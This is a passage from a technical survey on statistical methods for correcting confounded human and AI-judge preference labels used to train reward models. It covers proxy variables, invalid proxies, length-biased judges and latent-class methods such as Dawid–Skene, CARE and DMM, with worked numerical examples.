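A reward model requires more estimates than this example. Tiredness may change how raters respond to length, formatting and tone by different amounts, and the bridge has to estimate each change from the same catch pairs. It may be possible to measure only some of these changes. Developers could correct for length, since every comparison provides information about it, but not for features that appear in only a few hundred pairs.

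## Invalid proxies and shared bias

More labels eventually make up for a weak proxy, but not for an invalid one. If a proxy breaks one of the independence conditions, the estimate converges to a wrong value as the data grow, and its confidence interval narrows around that value. This error can be larger than the confounding bias the correction was meant to remove.

### Faults in proxies for fatigue

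In the example of fresh and tired raters, a large length gap makes raters 5 percentage points more likely to choose the longer response. Suppose the platform has no catch pairs, so the analyst uses the time a rater spends on each comparison as the outcome-side proxy W. Tired raters finish 8 seconds sooner, but all raters also finish large-gap pairs 2 seconds sooner, perhaps because one response is very short. The analyst mistakes those 2 seconds for a quarter of the 8-second effect of tiredness. Since tiredness raises the share choosing the longer response by 20 points, the analyst wrongly attributes 5 points to tiredness and estimates that the length gap has no effect. If large-gap pairs took 2 seconds longer instead, the estimate would be 10 points.

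The comparison itself affects W, so the time spent on the previous comparison would be a safer proxy, as long as a rater's successive choices of comparison are related only through tiredness.

Position in the session, the treatment-side proxy Z, can fail by affecting the label directly. Suppose the vendor changes the rubric partway through, and the new wording makes raters 2 points more likely to choose the longer response, whatever the gap. The labels then differ by 12.7 points between early and late comparisons instead of 10.7, while catch-pair failures still differ by 21.4. The analyst concludes that tiredness affects the labels 0.59 times as much as catch-pair failures, when the true ratio is 0.5, and estimates the effect of the gap at 4.0 points.

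That error is small because position is a strong proxy here. If fresh raters did 48% of their work late in the session and tired raters 52%, the same 2-point change would move the estimate from 5 points to −19. Recording the rubric used for each label would fix the problem, since the analyst could then compare only labels made under the same rubric.

Z can also affect W. If the platform reuses catch pairs, raters may recognise them later in the session. Suppose this lowers the late failure rate by 5 points in both rater states. The failure rate then understates the increase in rater fatigue late in the session, and the estimated effect falls to 3.3 points.

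### A judge that shares the raters' preference for length

Length bias has a similar problem when the outcome-side proxy is an AI judge's score for quality. As before, let A be the length gap, U the quality gap, τ the raters' habit of rewarding length and γ their response to quality. Leaving out noise, the labels and the judge's scores are

L = τA + γU and W = ωU + λA,

where ω is the judge's sensitivity to quality and λ is its own preference for length. A valid outcome-side proxy would have λ = 0. Solving the second equation for U and substituting it into the first gives

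L = (τ − γλ/ω) · A + (γ/ω) · W.

With a valid treatment-side proxy, the two-proxy method recovers exactly these coefficients, so the estimated length effect is τ − γλ/ω instead of τ. If the judge and the raters favour length equally relative to their sensitivity to quality (λ/ω = τ/γ), the estimate is zero and the raters' bias is completely hidden.

The table gives the estimate for the earlier example, where τ is 0.05 and γ is 0.20.

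| Judge's preference for length (λ) | ω = 1 | ω = 0.5 | ω = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

A judge that is less sensitive to quality is a weaker proxy, and the same preference for length biases the estimate more. When the estimate is −0.05, the analyst would conclude that raters penalise length and add 0.05A to the labels to compensate. The corrected labels would be 0.10A + 0.20U, with twice the original bias.

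A reward model trained on the same labels is the worst choice of judge. If it fits the labels perfectly, its score is proportional to τA + γU, so λ/ω equals τ/γ and the estimated length effect is zero, no matter how biased the raters were. A judge trained on other people's preferences would have much the same problem if those people shared the raters' bias.

The data cannot reveal this problem, because the bridge equation holds exactly for a length-biased judge and the equation's errors therefore average zero at every value of Z. Adding treatment-side proxies would not reveal it either, since they would all give the same wrong answer.

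Ordinary adjustment can also be more accurate than the two-proxy method here. Suppose that ω is 1 and the judge's scores also contain noise with a variance of 1. When λ is 0.25, ordinary adjustment, which regresses the labels on length and the judge's score, estimates a length effect of 0.10. The two-proxy method estimates zero, and the two errors are equal in size. When λ is 0.50, ordinary adjustment is more accurate, with an estimate of 0.08 compared with −0.05 from the two-proxy method.

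One remedy is to use the judge's score as the treatment-side proxy, Z, instead of the outcome-side proxy. A length-biased score can be valid in this role because the treatment is allowed to affect Z. The outcome-side proxy must then be a measurement that length cannot affect, such as an expert's grade for a summary of fixed length.

Developers could also measure λ by padding responses without changing their content and recording how much the judge's scores change. Subtracting λA from the scores would make them a valid proxy again. If λ is uncertain, developers could calculate the true effect for several plausible values by adding λ times the estimated coefficient on W to the estimated length effect. For example, if the estimated length effect is zero and the coefficient is 0.20, the true effect is 0.02 if λ is 0.10 and 0.05 if λ is 0.25.

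Judges and raters may also have opposite biases. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models preferred padded answers but people disliked them. If τ is −0.05, γ is 0.40 and the judge has λ = 0.25 and ω = 1, the estimate is −0.15, three times the raters' real dislike of length.

### Hidden influences that the proxies miss

Proxies for tiredness may have none of these faults and still miss another confounder, such as expertise. Cobzaru, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias formulas for violations of proximal identification assumptions*, work out the resulting bias in a linear model. In their medical example, doctors trained to favour heart catheters may also favour other treatments that affect survival, but a patient's blood tests carry no information about the doctor's training.

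Suppose the second confounder is unrelated to both proxies and to tiredness, and neither hidden variable changes the effect of the treatment. The two-proxy method then removes the bias from tiredness, but the bias from the second confounder becomes

its original bias / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between tiredness and the treatment. This would also happen if the analyst observed tiredness and adjusted for it directly, because the adjustment leaves less variation in the treatment.

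In the fatigue example, ρ is 0.4 and tiredness adds 8 points to the apparent effect of a large gap. If expertise lowered that effect by 6 points, the two biases would mostly cancel, leaving an error of 2 points in the raw comparison. The correction would remove the tiredness bias but increase the expertise bias to about 7 points, so the corrected estimate would be further from the truth.

The proxies can also share a cause that has nothing to do with the treatment or the label. Let a be the part of the association between Z and W, at a given treatment, that comes from tiredness, and b the part that comes from the irrelevant cause. In the same linear model, the remaining bias is

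raw bias · b / (a + b).

For instance, a slow internet connection might lengthen sessions and make catch pairs time out, which the platform counts as failures. That makes b positive. If a is three times b, a quarter of the raw bias remains, or 2 of the 8 points. Experience could make b negative, since experienced raters may work longer sessions and recognise the catch pairs. If a is 3, the correction overshoots by 4 points when b is −1 and by 16 when b is −2, and the error grows without limit as b approaches −3.

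Cobzaru and colleagues prove that the two-proxy estimate is less biased than the raw comparison if a and b have the same sign. The 2022 preprint of *Bias Formulas for Violations of Proximal Identification Assumptions* tentatively recommends choosing positively associated proxies. But the data show only the sum of a and b. If a = 3 and b = −2, the association is positive, yet the correction doubles the size of the bias.

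Analysts can run a sensitivity analysis by choosing plausible ranges for the unknown strengths, drawing many combinations, and using these formulas to calculate the bias for each one. The resulting distribution of possible errors depends on the linear model and the chosen ranges. The formulas also assume that Z does not affect the outcome and that the treatment does not affect W, so they do not cover a change of rubric or a length-biased judge.

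Simulations can include such faults. *Flexible Doubly Robust Proximal Causal Inference for Censored Outcomes* (2026) describes a stress test that weakens both proxies while holding the confounding fixed. It separately gives Z a direct effect on the outcome and recalculates the true treatment effect for each violation size. Developers could run a similar test on simulated labels before correcting real ones.

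### How much violation an estimate can tolerate

Huang and McCartan compare ordinary adjustment, instrumental variables and the two-proxy method when none of their assumptions holds exactly. Their formula for the two-proxy bias has one term for an invalid treatment-side proxy and one for an invalid outcome-side proxy, W. The second term is multiplied by the hidden variable's effect on the outcome, so an invalid W adds the most bias when confounding is strong, which is when a correction is most needed.

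They summarise each method with a robustness value, which is the largest violation, measured as a share of otherwise unexplained variation, that still guarantees a bias below a chosen threshold. For the Polish surveillance study, they set the threshold at the size of each estimate, since a bias that large could mean there was no effect. The number of collaborating priests was both the instrument and the treatment-side proxy, and former Russian occupation of the area was the outcome-side proxy.

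| Method | Estimated effect on individual protest | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adjustment | −0.30 | 33% |
| Instrumental variable | −0.81 | 1.7% |
| Two proxies | −0.63 | 1.1% |

To judge whether such violations are plausible, they estimated how badly each method's assumptions would fail if the hidden confounder were as strong as a recorded variable, such as wealth or population. For ordinary adjustment, the largest violation was 4.5%, below the 33% the method could tolerate. For the two-proxy method, the violations were 9% to 10%, about eight or nine times what the method could tolerate.

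These figures show that a two-proxy estimate may depend on its conditions holding almost exactly. They do not show that ordinary adjustment was closer to the truth, because violations of the proxy conditions can cancel each other out and the robustness values refer to different assumptions. Huang and McCartan assume that both proxies precede the treatment, so their results do not directly apply to a judge that scores the responses.

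Their framework also shows what an analyst accepts by trusting the proxies. In the fatigue example, ordinary adjustment for both proxies gives an effect of 9.6 points, and the two-proxy method gives 5.0. An analyst who reports 5.0 is also claiming that tiredness still inflates the ordinary adjusted estimate by 4.6 points, and can consider whether that is believable.

### Methods that tolerate some invalid proxies

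If a platform records several candidate treatment-side proxies, the analyst may not need all of them to be valid. Yu, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025), in *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies*, require only that at least g of K candidates are valid. The analyst chooses g but does not have to know which candidates are valid, and the valid ones need not be a majority.

The fortified version checks the bridge function's errors only against functions of Z and A that average zero once any K − g of the candidates are fixed, rather than against all functions of Z and A. Suppose position in the session affects the labels directly and time since the last break does not. The bridge function then leaves an error that depends on position. The permitted functions average zero at each position, so they are uncorrelated with this error, and the error no longer distorts the estimate.

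Allowing for invalid proxies requires a stronger completeness condition, because fewer functions are available to determine the bridge. With two candidate proxies, one of them valid, the information has to come from interactions between the candidates or between a candidate and the treatment. In the fatigue example, catch-pair failures rise by the same amount over the session for small and large gaps, so the interaction between position and gap provides no information.

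Yu and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated datasets of 3,000 observations each. The true effect was 2, and one of the two candidates was valid. The simulation has a strong interaction, because the valid candidate's relation to the hidden variable reverses with the treatment.

| Method | Size of bias | Standard deviation | Coverage of 95% intervals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortified, valid candidate unknown | 0.000 | 0.033 | 96.2 |
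| Two proxies, using the valid candidate | 0.001 | 0.027 | 96.3 |
| Two proxies, using the invalid candidate | 0.260 | 0.221 | 45.2 |
| Ordinary adjustment | 0.156 | 0.011 | 0 |

The fortified estimator combines several models and stays accurate in large samples if certain subsets of them are correct. It did almost as well as an estimator that knew the right candidate, while using the wrong candidate was worse than ignoring hidden confounding. With a misspecified outcome bridge, the bias stayed below 0.01 but the standard deviation rose to 0.218.

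They also applied it to the heart-catheter records that Ghassami and colleagues had reanalysed, with eight candidate proxies. Assuming that at least g of these were valid, they estimated that the catheter shortened survival over 30 days by 1.25, 1.28, 1.41 and 1.20 days for g = 2, 4, 6 and 8. The similarity is reassuring, because the estimates should agree whenever g does not exceed the true number of valid proxies. But a version based only on the outcome bridge had confidence intervals up to 33 days wide.

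*Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (Rakshit, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2023) uses a linear model and requires more than half of the candidates to be valid. It divides each candidate's association with the outcome by its association with W. Valid candidates all give the same ratio in large samples. In the fatigue example that ratio is 0.50, whereas position under a changing rubric gives 0.59. If most candidates are valid, the median ratio is correct. A penalised regression, the adaptive LASSO, then identifies the candidates that appear to affect the outcome directly, and the analyst adjusts for those as ordinary control variables.

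In simulations with 2,500 observations and three invalid candidates out of ten, this method had almost no bias, while treating all ten as valid gave a bias of 0.156. The typical error was 0.009 with four invalid candidates and rose to 0.086 with five, when the valid ones no longer formed a majority.

Both methods as described so far need a valid outcome-side proxy, so neither corrects for a length-biased judge. Rakshit and colleagues extend theirs to several candidate outcome-side proxies by repeating the analysis with each one and taking the median estimate, which requires more than half of these candidates to be valid too. They simulated invalid candidates that depended directly on the treatment, the same fault as a judge that favours length. With three of ten treatment-side candidates invalid, the median estimate's bias was 0.003 when four of ten outcome-side candidates were invalid, −0.111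 with five and −0.233 with six. With six invalid on each side, it was −2.270.

In the heart-catheter data, each of ten blood measurements served in turn as the outcome-side proxy. The estimates ranged from −1.81 to −1.31 days, with a median of −1.40 and a 95% confidence interval from −2.63 to −0.22. The procedure flagged bilirubin as invalid in all nine analyses where it was a candidate treatment-side proxy, which is medically plausible because high bilirubin can itself affect survival. Using the same measurements in both roles required the further assumption that the valid ones directly affect neither the treatment nor survival.

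A majority rule works when a fault affects a minority of proxies, but most AI judges may share a preference for length, especially if their developers trained them on similar human labels. Suppose seven of ten judges have λ/ω = 0.25 and the other three have no preference for length. In the earlier example, the seven give an estimated length effect of zero and the three give the correct 0.05, so the median is zero. Discarding the three as outliers would make the results look more consistent but would not correct the raters' bias.

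## Several raters or judges as measurements of hidden quality

The two-proxy method treats the label as an outcome and estimates what share of raters would choose y, without deciding which response is better. Another family of methods treats which response is better as the hidden variable, and each rater's or AI judge's choice as an imperfect measurement of it. All the measurements play the same role, so these methods don't require a variable that the comparison cannot affect. They do require at least three measurements whose errors are unrelated.

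Dawid and Skene proposed the standard model in 1979. It assumes that each item has one unobserved true label and that raters err independently given that label. Each rater has their own error rates, which may depend on whether the true label is 0 or 1. The model therefore gives more weight to accurate raters, whereas a majority vote weights all raters equally.

For a preference label, the true label would be 1 if y is the better response. This definition works for a mathematical proof, but less well for tone, where people legitimately differ. If 60% of raters prefer a technical answer and 40% a plain one, the model implies that one answer is correct and that all raters who prefer the other are mistaken.

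### Why two measurements are too few

Suppose that y is better in half of all comparisons, that each rater is equally accurate whichever response is better, and that two raters agree on 68% of comparisons. Both could be right 80% of the time, because they would then both be right on 64% of comparisons and both wrong on 4%. Or one could always be right and the other right 68% of the time. The two explanations predict the same distribution of answers, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

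If a third rater also agrees with each of the others 68% of the time, the first rater can't be perfect. If the first rater were perfect, the other two would each be right 68% of the time and would agree with each other on only 56% of comparisons.

In general, the unknowns are the share of comparisons in which y is better and two error rates for each rater. With two raters, there are five unknowns, but the table of their joint answers contains only three free numbers. With three raters, there are seven unknowns and seven free numbers. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, explain the general condition, which comes from Kruskal's work on three-way arrays. Each measurement has a rank, roughly the number of hidden categories it can tell apart, and for K categories the three ranks must add up to at least 2K + 2. For two categories, the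 ranks must add up to 6, which three informative yes-or-no raters achieve. For three categories, such as better, worse and tied, they must add up to 8, so the raters would need a scale with more than two marks.

The answers alone do not show which category is which. Those in the example are equally consistent with all three raters being wrong 80% of the time, so the analyst has to assume, for instance, that one particular rater does better than chance.

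A bigger problem is that the hidden category the model recovers is whatever makes the raters agree, which may not be quality. Suppose three AI judges ignore quality and each choose the longer response 90% of the time, with independent errors. The model would fit their answers perfectly and estimate each judge's accuracy at 90%, but the hidden category would be which response is longer.

### Recovering a hidden rater state

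The same argument can recover a confounder such as fatigue. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (Sood and Shah, 2026) describes confounded data as a mixture of hidden groups that an analyst can try to separate.

Saha, Bates and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning*, do this with three proxies that are independent given a hidden variable with a fixed number of categories. Each proxy may affect both the treatment and the outcome, which the two-proxy method does not allow. The analyst first estimates how common each category is and how the proxies behave within it, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each observation belongs to each category. A regression weighted by these probabilities gives a treatment model for each category. The analyst then updates the probabilities using each observation's treatment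 and fits the outcome models in the same way.

In the example of fresh and tired raters, the label could be the third measurement, alongside time in the session and the catch pair, if we also assume that a failed catch pair has no effect of its own on the label. From these three measurements, we can then calculate that among large-gap pairs, tired raters supplied 70% of the labels, and that fresh raters chose the longer response 55% of the time and tired raters 75%. The two-proxy method needed a separate group of raters known to be fresh to obtain the 55%.

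This extra information depends on the number of rater states. If raters can be fresh, tired or distressed, three two-valued measurements no longer satisfy Kruskal's condition. Saha and colleagues assume the number of states is known, and suggest estimating it in practice from a sharp drop in the singular values of a matrix relating two of the proxies. Their main method also assumes a continuous treatment and outcome, so it would need adapting to preference labels.

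### CARE

AI judges often make the same mistakes, which violates Dawid and Skene's independence assumption. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) therefore models judges' scores as depending on both quality and hidden confounders, such as a shared preference for length. It also allows direct links between some judges.

The first step separates the direct links from the hidden factors. Inverting the covariance matrix of the scores gives the precision matrix Θ. In a Gaussian model, a zero in this matrix means that two judges' scores are unrelated once the other judges' scores are known. If the hidden factors were observed, most entries would be zero, because only a few judges have direct links. Leaving the factors out adds a pattern that can spread across all the judges but has only as many independent directions as there are factors. So

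Θ = S − R,

where S is sparse, meaning mostly zeros, and R has low rank, meaning few directions. CARE finds the two parts by minimising the squared error of this equation plus penalties that favour zeros in S and few directions in R.

One version, CARE-SVD, is meant for continuous scores. It takes the strongest direction in R as quality and weights the judges accordingly. The other, CARE-Tensor, uses S to sort the judges into three groups with no direct links between them, then applies the three-measurement argument to the groups. With two levels of quality and two levels of one confounder, there are four hidden categories. A tensor decomposition splits the average products of scores from the three groups into one component per category, which gives the judges' average scores in each category. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a response is good.

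Neither version can determine from the scores alone which factor is quality. Zhao and colleagues assume that quality is the strongest shared influence and that confounders are weaker or affect only some judges. CARE-Tensor also relies on this assumption when it ranks the four categories along the strongest direction in R and treats the top two as good.

They tested CARE on 12 datasets, using 11 to 20 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Six datasets had numerical scores. The table gives the average absolute error on each dataset's own scale, and the middle column shows the best result from four simpler ways to combine the scores, including majority vote.

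| Dataset | Majority vote | Best simpler method | CARE-SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 31.15 | 29.07 | 27.63 |
| FeedbackQA (answers) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Review-5K (research papers) | 2.61 | 2.27 | 1.96 |
| Summaries | 1.42 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| UltraFeedback (AI responses) | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

CARE's headline result is an error reduction of up to 26.8% relative to majority vote on UltraFeedback. Relative to the best simpler method on that dataset, the reduction is about 8%.

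The other six datasets had binary labels, and five of them recorded preferences between two responses. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The comparison on these datasets included seven simpler methods, such as Dawid–Skene.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best simpler method | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| PKU, better response | 70.1 | 55.1 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
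| PKU, safer response | 69.8 | 54.8 | 73.5 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP (Stanford preferences) | 62.6 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summaries | 60.0 | 70.5 | 71.8 | 69.5 | 81.4 |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 69.1 | 73.5 | 73.9 | 77.8 | 74.9 |

CARE-Tensor beat every simpler method on five of the six datasets, but CARE-SVD did worse than majority vote on three. A developer without reference labels would not know which version to trust. Zhao and colleagues also used reference labels, from the 15% of each dataset set aside for validation, to choose the penalty weights.

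Most of the reference labels come from people, and UltraFeedback's come partly from GPT-4. If these raters share the judges' preference for longer responses, removing that preference could lower the measured accuracy.

Tests that altered the answers avoid this problem. When Zhao and colleagues used answers with added emojis or decorative formatting, the combined score moved by 0.38 points out of 10 with CARE-SVD and by 0.51 with a simple average. With a fake citation, it moved by 0.23 points with CARE-SVD and by 0.33 with the simple average.

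### When every judge favours length

In another test, Zhao and colleagues combined scores from ten language models, two human annotators and two simple programs, one of which scored answers by length. CARE-SVD's strongest factor gave substantial weight to most of the more capable models and to both annotators. The second factor depended mainly on the length program and one small model. The rule worked here because few of the judges favoured length.

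Suppose instead that every judge's score is 0.5Q + C plus its own noise, where Q is quality and C is length, both with a variance of 1 and unrelated to each other. The judges' scores then share only one direction, and CARE-SVD gives all the judges the same weight, as a simple average does. In the combined score, one extra unit of length counts as much as two of quality. Adding more judges would make the measurement of this mixture more precise but would not separate quality from length.

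Small differences between judges barely help separate quality from length. If half of the judges give length a weight of 0.8 and the other half 1.2, the strongest factor is about 0.44Q + 0.90C. The other factor, 0.90Q − 0.44C, accounts for less than 1% of the shared variation and still mixes quality with length. The theory behind CARE-SVD excludes such cases by assuming that the judges' links to quality are orthogonal to their links to length, which is impossible if every judge rewards both.

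CARE-Tensor would mislabel some answers even if it recovered the four categories perfectly. With quality and length each coded as 0 or 1, the judges' average scores are 1.5 for good long answers, 1.0 for bad long ones, 0.5 for good short ones and 0 for bad short ones, so the rule would label both kinds of long answer as good.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar failure in a simulation where most of the judges' scores depended only on a confounder. As the confounder's influence grew, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards chance. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but it received the correct grouping of the scores and a small set of true labels to show which categories were good.

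They suggest two other ways to identify the quality factor. One is to favor factors that affect many judges about equally, but this would also select length here. The other is to use a small set of human ratings, which would help only if the human raters do not share the judges' taste. Verifiable answers, such as the concise and wordy mathematics solutions that Fein and colleagues used, would be a safer reference.

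### Independence given the text

Egami and Shin handle shared errors by conditioning on observed features. Their method, debiased inference with multiple imperfect measurements (DMM), is meant for social scientists who label texts with language models and then use the labels in a regression. It assumes that the labels are independent given the true label and the observed features, which can include the text's length, its embedding, the order of the tasks or a measure of the annotator's fatigue.

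A shared taste for length no longer breaks the assumption if length is among the features. Suppose that for large length gaps, a judge chooses the longer response 90% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it is worse. The analyst estimates these rates separately for each size of gap and converts the judge's answer, coded 1 for the longer response and 0 for the shorter, into

M = (answer − 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.6).

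M is 1.33 if the judge chose the longer response and −2 otherwise. Its average is 1 when the longer response is better and 0 when it is worse, so M is a bridge function for the true label. At every length gap, the judge still has to choose the longer response more often when it is better than when it is worse. If the judge always chose the longer response, the denominator would be zero.

Errors in the estimated rates would bias M directly, so Egami and Shin combine the judges. For three judges, their robust bridge is

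H = M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃.

Because the judges' errors are independent, the average of each product is the product of the averages, which is correct since 1 × 1 = 1 and 0 × 0 = 0. The weights cancel or shrink small errors in those averages. If wrong rates raise the average of M₁ from 1 to 1.1 and the other two averages are correct, the average of H is exactly 1. If all three averages are 1.1, the average of H is 0.968, so an error of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.03. With more than three judges, the method averages the products over all pairs and all triples.

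With three yes-or-no labels, the model has as many unknowns as the data have free numbers, so a good fit does not support the assumption. A fourth label adds six testable restrictions for each combination of features, and a fifth brings the total to 20. Analysts can also compare the estimates from different sets of three or more labels, which should agree apart from sampling error. However, judges with independent errors would pass both tests even if they all measured the same wrong thing, such as length when the features omit it.

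Egami and Shin therefore also recommend choosing judges likely to err for different reasons, such as models from different families. If two models make similar errors, the analyst can treat their joint answers as one measurement, provided at least three independent groups remain. Human raters can be one of these groups even if they are less accurate than the models, as long as they do not see the models' answers.

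The simulation used the recorded characteristics of 12,973 political adverts and generated labels that met the independence assumption. The quantity to estimate was how much more often Facebook adverts promoted a candidate than television adverts did, a difference of 1.314 in log-odds. With the three best labels, majority vote had a bias of 0.186, and its 95% confidence intervals covered the true value in only 1.8% of runs. DMM had a bias of 0.002 and coverage of 94.8%. Even with 15 labels, majority vote's coverage was 53.8%.

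DMM did less well when the labels were poor. For adverts that contrasted two candidates, which were rarer, its typical error with three labels was 0.598. Using any one of those labels alone gave an error between 0.155 and 0.312. With five labels, DMM's error fell to 0.155.

A second test used real labels from three language models for 1,412 complaints by Chinese citizens, so the labels were not guaranteed to be independent. The regression estimated whether officials were less likely to pass a complaint upwards if it accused the prefecture's government of wrongdoing. Expert labels gave a coefficient of −1.04. The language models' labels, used one at a time, gave values from −1.87 to −0.39, and DMM gave −0.84. Over 500 resamples, DMM's intervals contained the expert value 86% of the time, which is short of 95% but much better than the 15% to 57% for the single labels. Both tests used a few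 ordinary variables as features, so they do not show that conditioning on text embeddings would work.

### A small sample of trusted labels

Design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference instead rely on experts to label a random sample of the items, which the analyst uses to correct predictions for the whole dataset. If y's predicted win rate is 69%, but in the sample its win rate is 4 points lower under the experts' labels than under the predictions, the corrected estimate is 65%. This works however correlated the AI judges' errors are, but the analyst needs to know each item's chance of entering the sample, and the experts' labels have to be right.

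On the Chinese complaints, design-based supervised learning with 500 expert labels gave an estimate of −1.28, slightly further from the expert value of −1.04 than DMM's estimate. But the intervals from design-based supervised learning contained the expert value in 98% of resamples.

Egami and Shin also combine the two approaches by using DMM's output as the prediction and correcting it with the expert sample. The result remains valid even if the independence assumption fails, and accurate judges make it more precise. Researchers can also use the expert sample to test independence directly by checking whether the judges' errors are correlated among similar items with the same true label.

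For preference data, the experts have to represent the target preference. If they are tired or favor padded answers, the correction will restore the bias that the developers wanted to remove. Experts are easiest to defend as a standard when answers can be checked. Several fallible measurements would be most useful for answers that can't be checked, but it is also least clear that those answers have a single true label.

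### Labels for a reward model

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Egami and Shin trained a reward model on their recovered labels. A substitute for the label must have the right average for each kind of comparison, and CARE's output does not. Suppose three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, and y is better in half of all comparisons but in 90% of those on one topic. CARE-Tensor's probabilities start from the overall share of 50%, so even if it recovered everything else correctly, they would average only 76% on this topic. The reward gap would be 1.18 instead of 2.20. To fix this, CARE would have to let the starting share depend on the features of the comparison.

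Egami and Shin's bridge does average 90% on that topic. They also have a version for a hidden outcome. For logistic regression, this amounts to replacing the missing label with H, which the Bradley–Terry loss allows. But individual values of H can be misleading. With the same three judges, H is 0.59 if all of them choose y and 2.07 if only two do, so a reward model that memorised single comparisons would learn to favour split decisions over unanimous ones. Developers could average H over similar comparisons first, or use the plain average of M₁, M₂ and M₃, which rises with each vote for y but does not protect against errors in the estimated rates.

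Assuming that every comparison has a true winner would also change what the reward means. The correct probability for any single pair would be 0 or 1, and the matching reward gap would be infinite. Gaps would be finite only because the model pools similar pairs, and they would describe how often one kind of response is better rather than how many people prefer it.

Using people instead of AI judges would require at least three independent choices for every comparison. NVIDIA kept only the three ratings that agreed best, which makes the raters look more accurate than they are and their errors look correlated, so developers would need the ratings from before this step. The roughly 6,400 raters each supplied only 20 to 30 ratings on average, too few to estimate how each rater's error rates vary with the text. The model would have to assume that similar raters make similar errors, and any shared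 influence missing from the features, such as an unrecorded change in fatigue, would again be counted as quality.

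## Tests on logged feedback and text, and the case for randomised data

No published study appears to have tested two-proxy correction on human preference labels. The closest work on such labels, the audit by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, does not correct them. Tests of the method's components use other data, mainly product ratings, clinical notes and simulated clicks.

Some research on reinforcement learning uses similar mathematics. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) treats an agent's previous and current observations as proxies for a hidden state, and *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) uses one proxy for the action and another for the reward. Both methods learn from recorded rewards, so they do not show how proxies would work with pairwise choices.

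### Recommender ratings

Online shops show expensive items mainly to wealthier customers, who may also have higher standards and give lower ratings. A recommender trained on these ratings could wrongly learn that people in general dislike expensive items. In *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to remove this kind of confounding without observing wealth.

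An earlier method, the Deconfounder, infers the hidden variable from the list of items that each user has seen. This is not enough, even if the inference is perfect. Suppose half of all users are wealthy, but only 20% of those with a particular viewing history are, and 60% of the people with that history like an item. They might include every wealthy user and half of the others, in which case 75% of the whole population would like the item. Or they might include no wealthy users and three-quarters of the others, which would lower the population figure to 37.5%. The data fit both. (The paper prints a range of 33% to 78% for this example, but its formula gives these figures.)

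A proxy for wealth, such as the average price of a user's recent purchases, can settle the question. Suppose a third of the people with this history are high spenders. Of the high spenders, 40% are wealthy and 50% like the item. Of the low spenders, 10% are wealthy and 65% like it. If w and n are the shares of wealthy and other users who like the item, then

0.4w + 0.6n = 0.50

0.1w + 0.9n = 0.65,

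so w is 0.2, n is 0.7 and the population figure is 45%. The calculation assumes that spending is related to ratings only through wealth and the items seen. It needs only one proxy because the viewing history provides the other measurement, by revealing how common wealth is in each group.

Zhang and colleagues used this idea in a method called iDCF. A neural network estimates each user's hidden variable from the items they saw and their features, which serve as the proxy. A rating model then learns from the observed feedback and this estimate. They trained iDCF on ordinary interactions from three recommender datasets and tested it on feedback about randomly chosen items. The table shows how well each method's top five recommendations matched what people liked, on a scale from 0 to 1.

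| Dataset | Users | Ordinary model | iDCF without the proxy | Best other method | iDCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 290 | 0.5524 | 0.5255 | 0.5529 | 0.5744 |
| Yahoo! R3 | 5,400 | 0.5629 | 0.6410 | 0.6395 | 0.6455 |
| KuaiRand | 23,533 | 0.3748 | 0.4072 | 0.4078 | 0.4093 |

iDCF did best on all three, but the proxy's own contribution was small on the two larger datasets. There, the version without it already achieved about 94% of the improvement over the ordinary model. The proxy mattered most on Coat, where inferring the hidden variable from viewing history alone made the recommendations worse. In simulations, it also made the inference more robust. When the items seen were mostly random, the inferred variable had a correlation of 0.61 with the true one, compared with 0.07 without the proxy.

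Besides the final test, Zhang and colleagues also needed randomised data to select each method's settings, using 30% of the feedback on randomly chosen items. They did not report how well a model trained directly on that 30% would perform, so the results do not show that using it to tune proxy methods is better than training on it.

### Proxies from two separate texts

Good proxies are hard to find in ordinary records. Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, proposed inferring them from text. In their example, a researcher compares two drugs for stroke but has no record of which patients had an irregular heartbeat. The researcher takes two notes on each patient, written by different staff before treatment, and uses a language model to judge from each note whether the patient probably has the condition. The models are zero-shot, meaning they are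 not trained on labelled examples of the task. One answer serves as Z and the other as W.

Asking two questions about the same note would not work. If an ambiguous phrase causes both models to make errors, those errors are related even among patients with the same condition, which violates the requirement that W be independent of Z given U. In the extreme case, both models always give the same answer. The first stage of two-stage regression then predicts W perfectly from Z, so the second stage adjusts for W as if it were the hidden variable, which is ordinary adjustment for an imperfect measurement.

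The text must also be written before the treatment, because a later note may mention the drug or the patient's recovery, and a proxy inferred from that note would include that information.

Chen and colleagues first tested these rules on synthetic data, with four numbers standing in for each text and a true effect of 1.3.

| Models | Texts | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Odds ratio of Z and W (95% interval) |
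|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Two | 1.304 | 1.209–1.394 | 1.35–1.42 |
| Two | Two | 1.343 | 1.273–1.425 | 1.82–1.94 |
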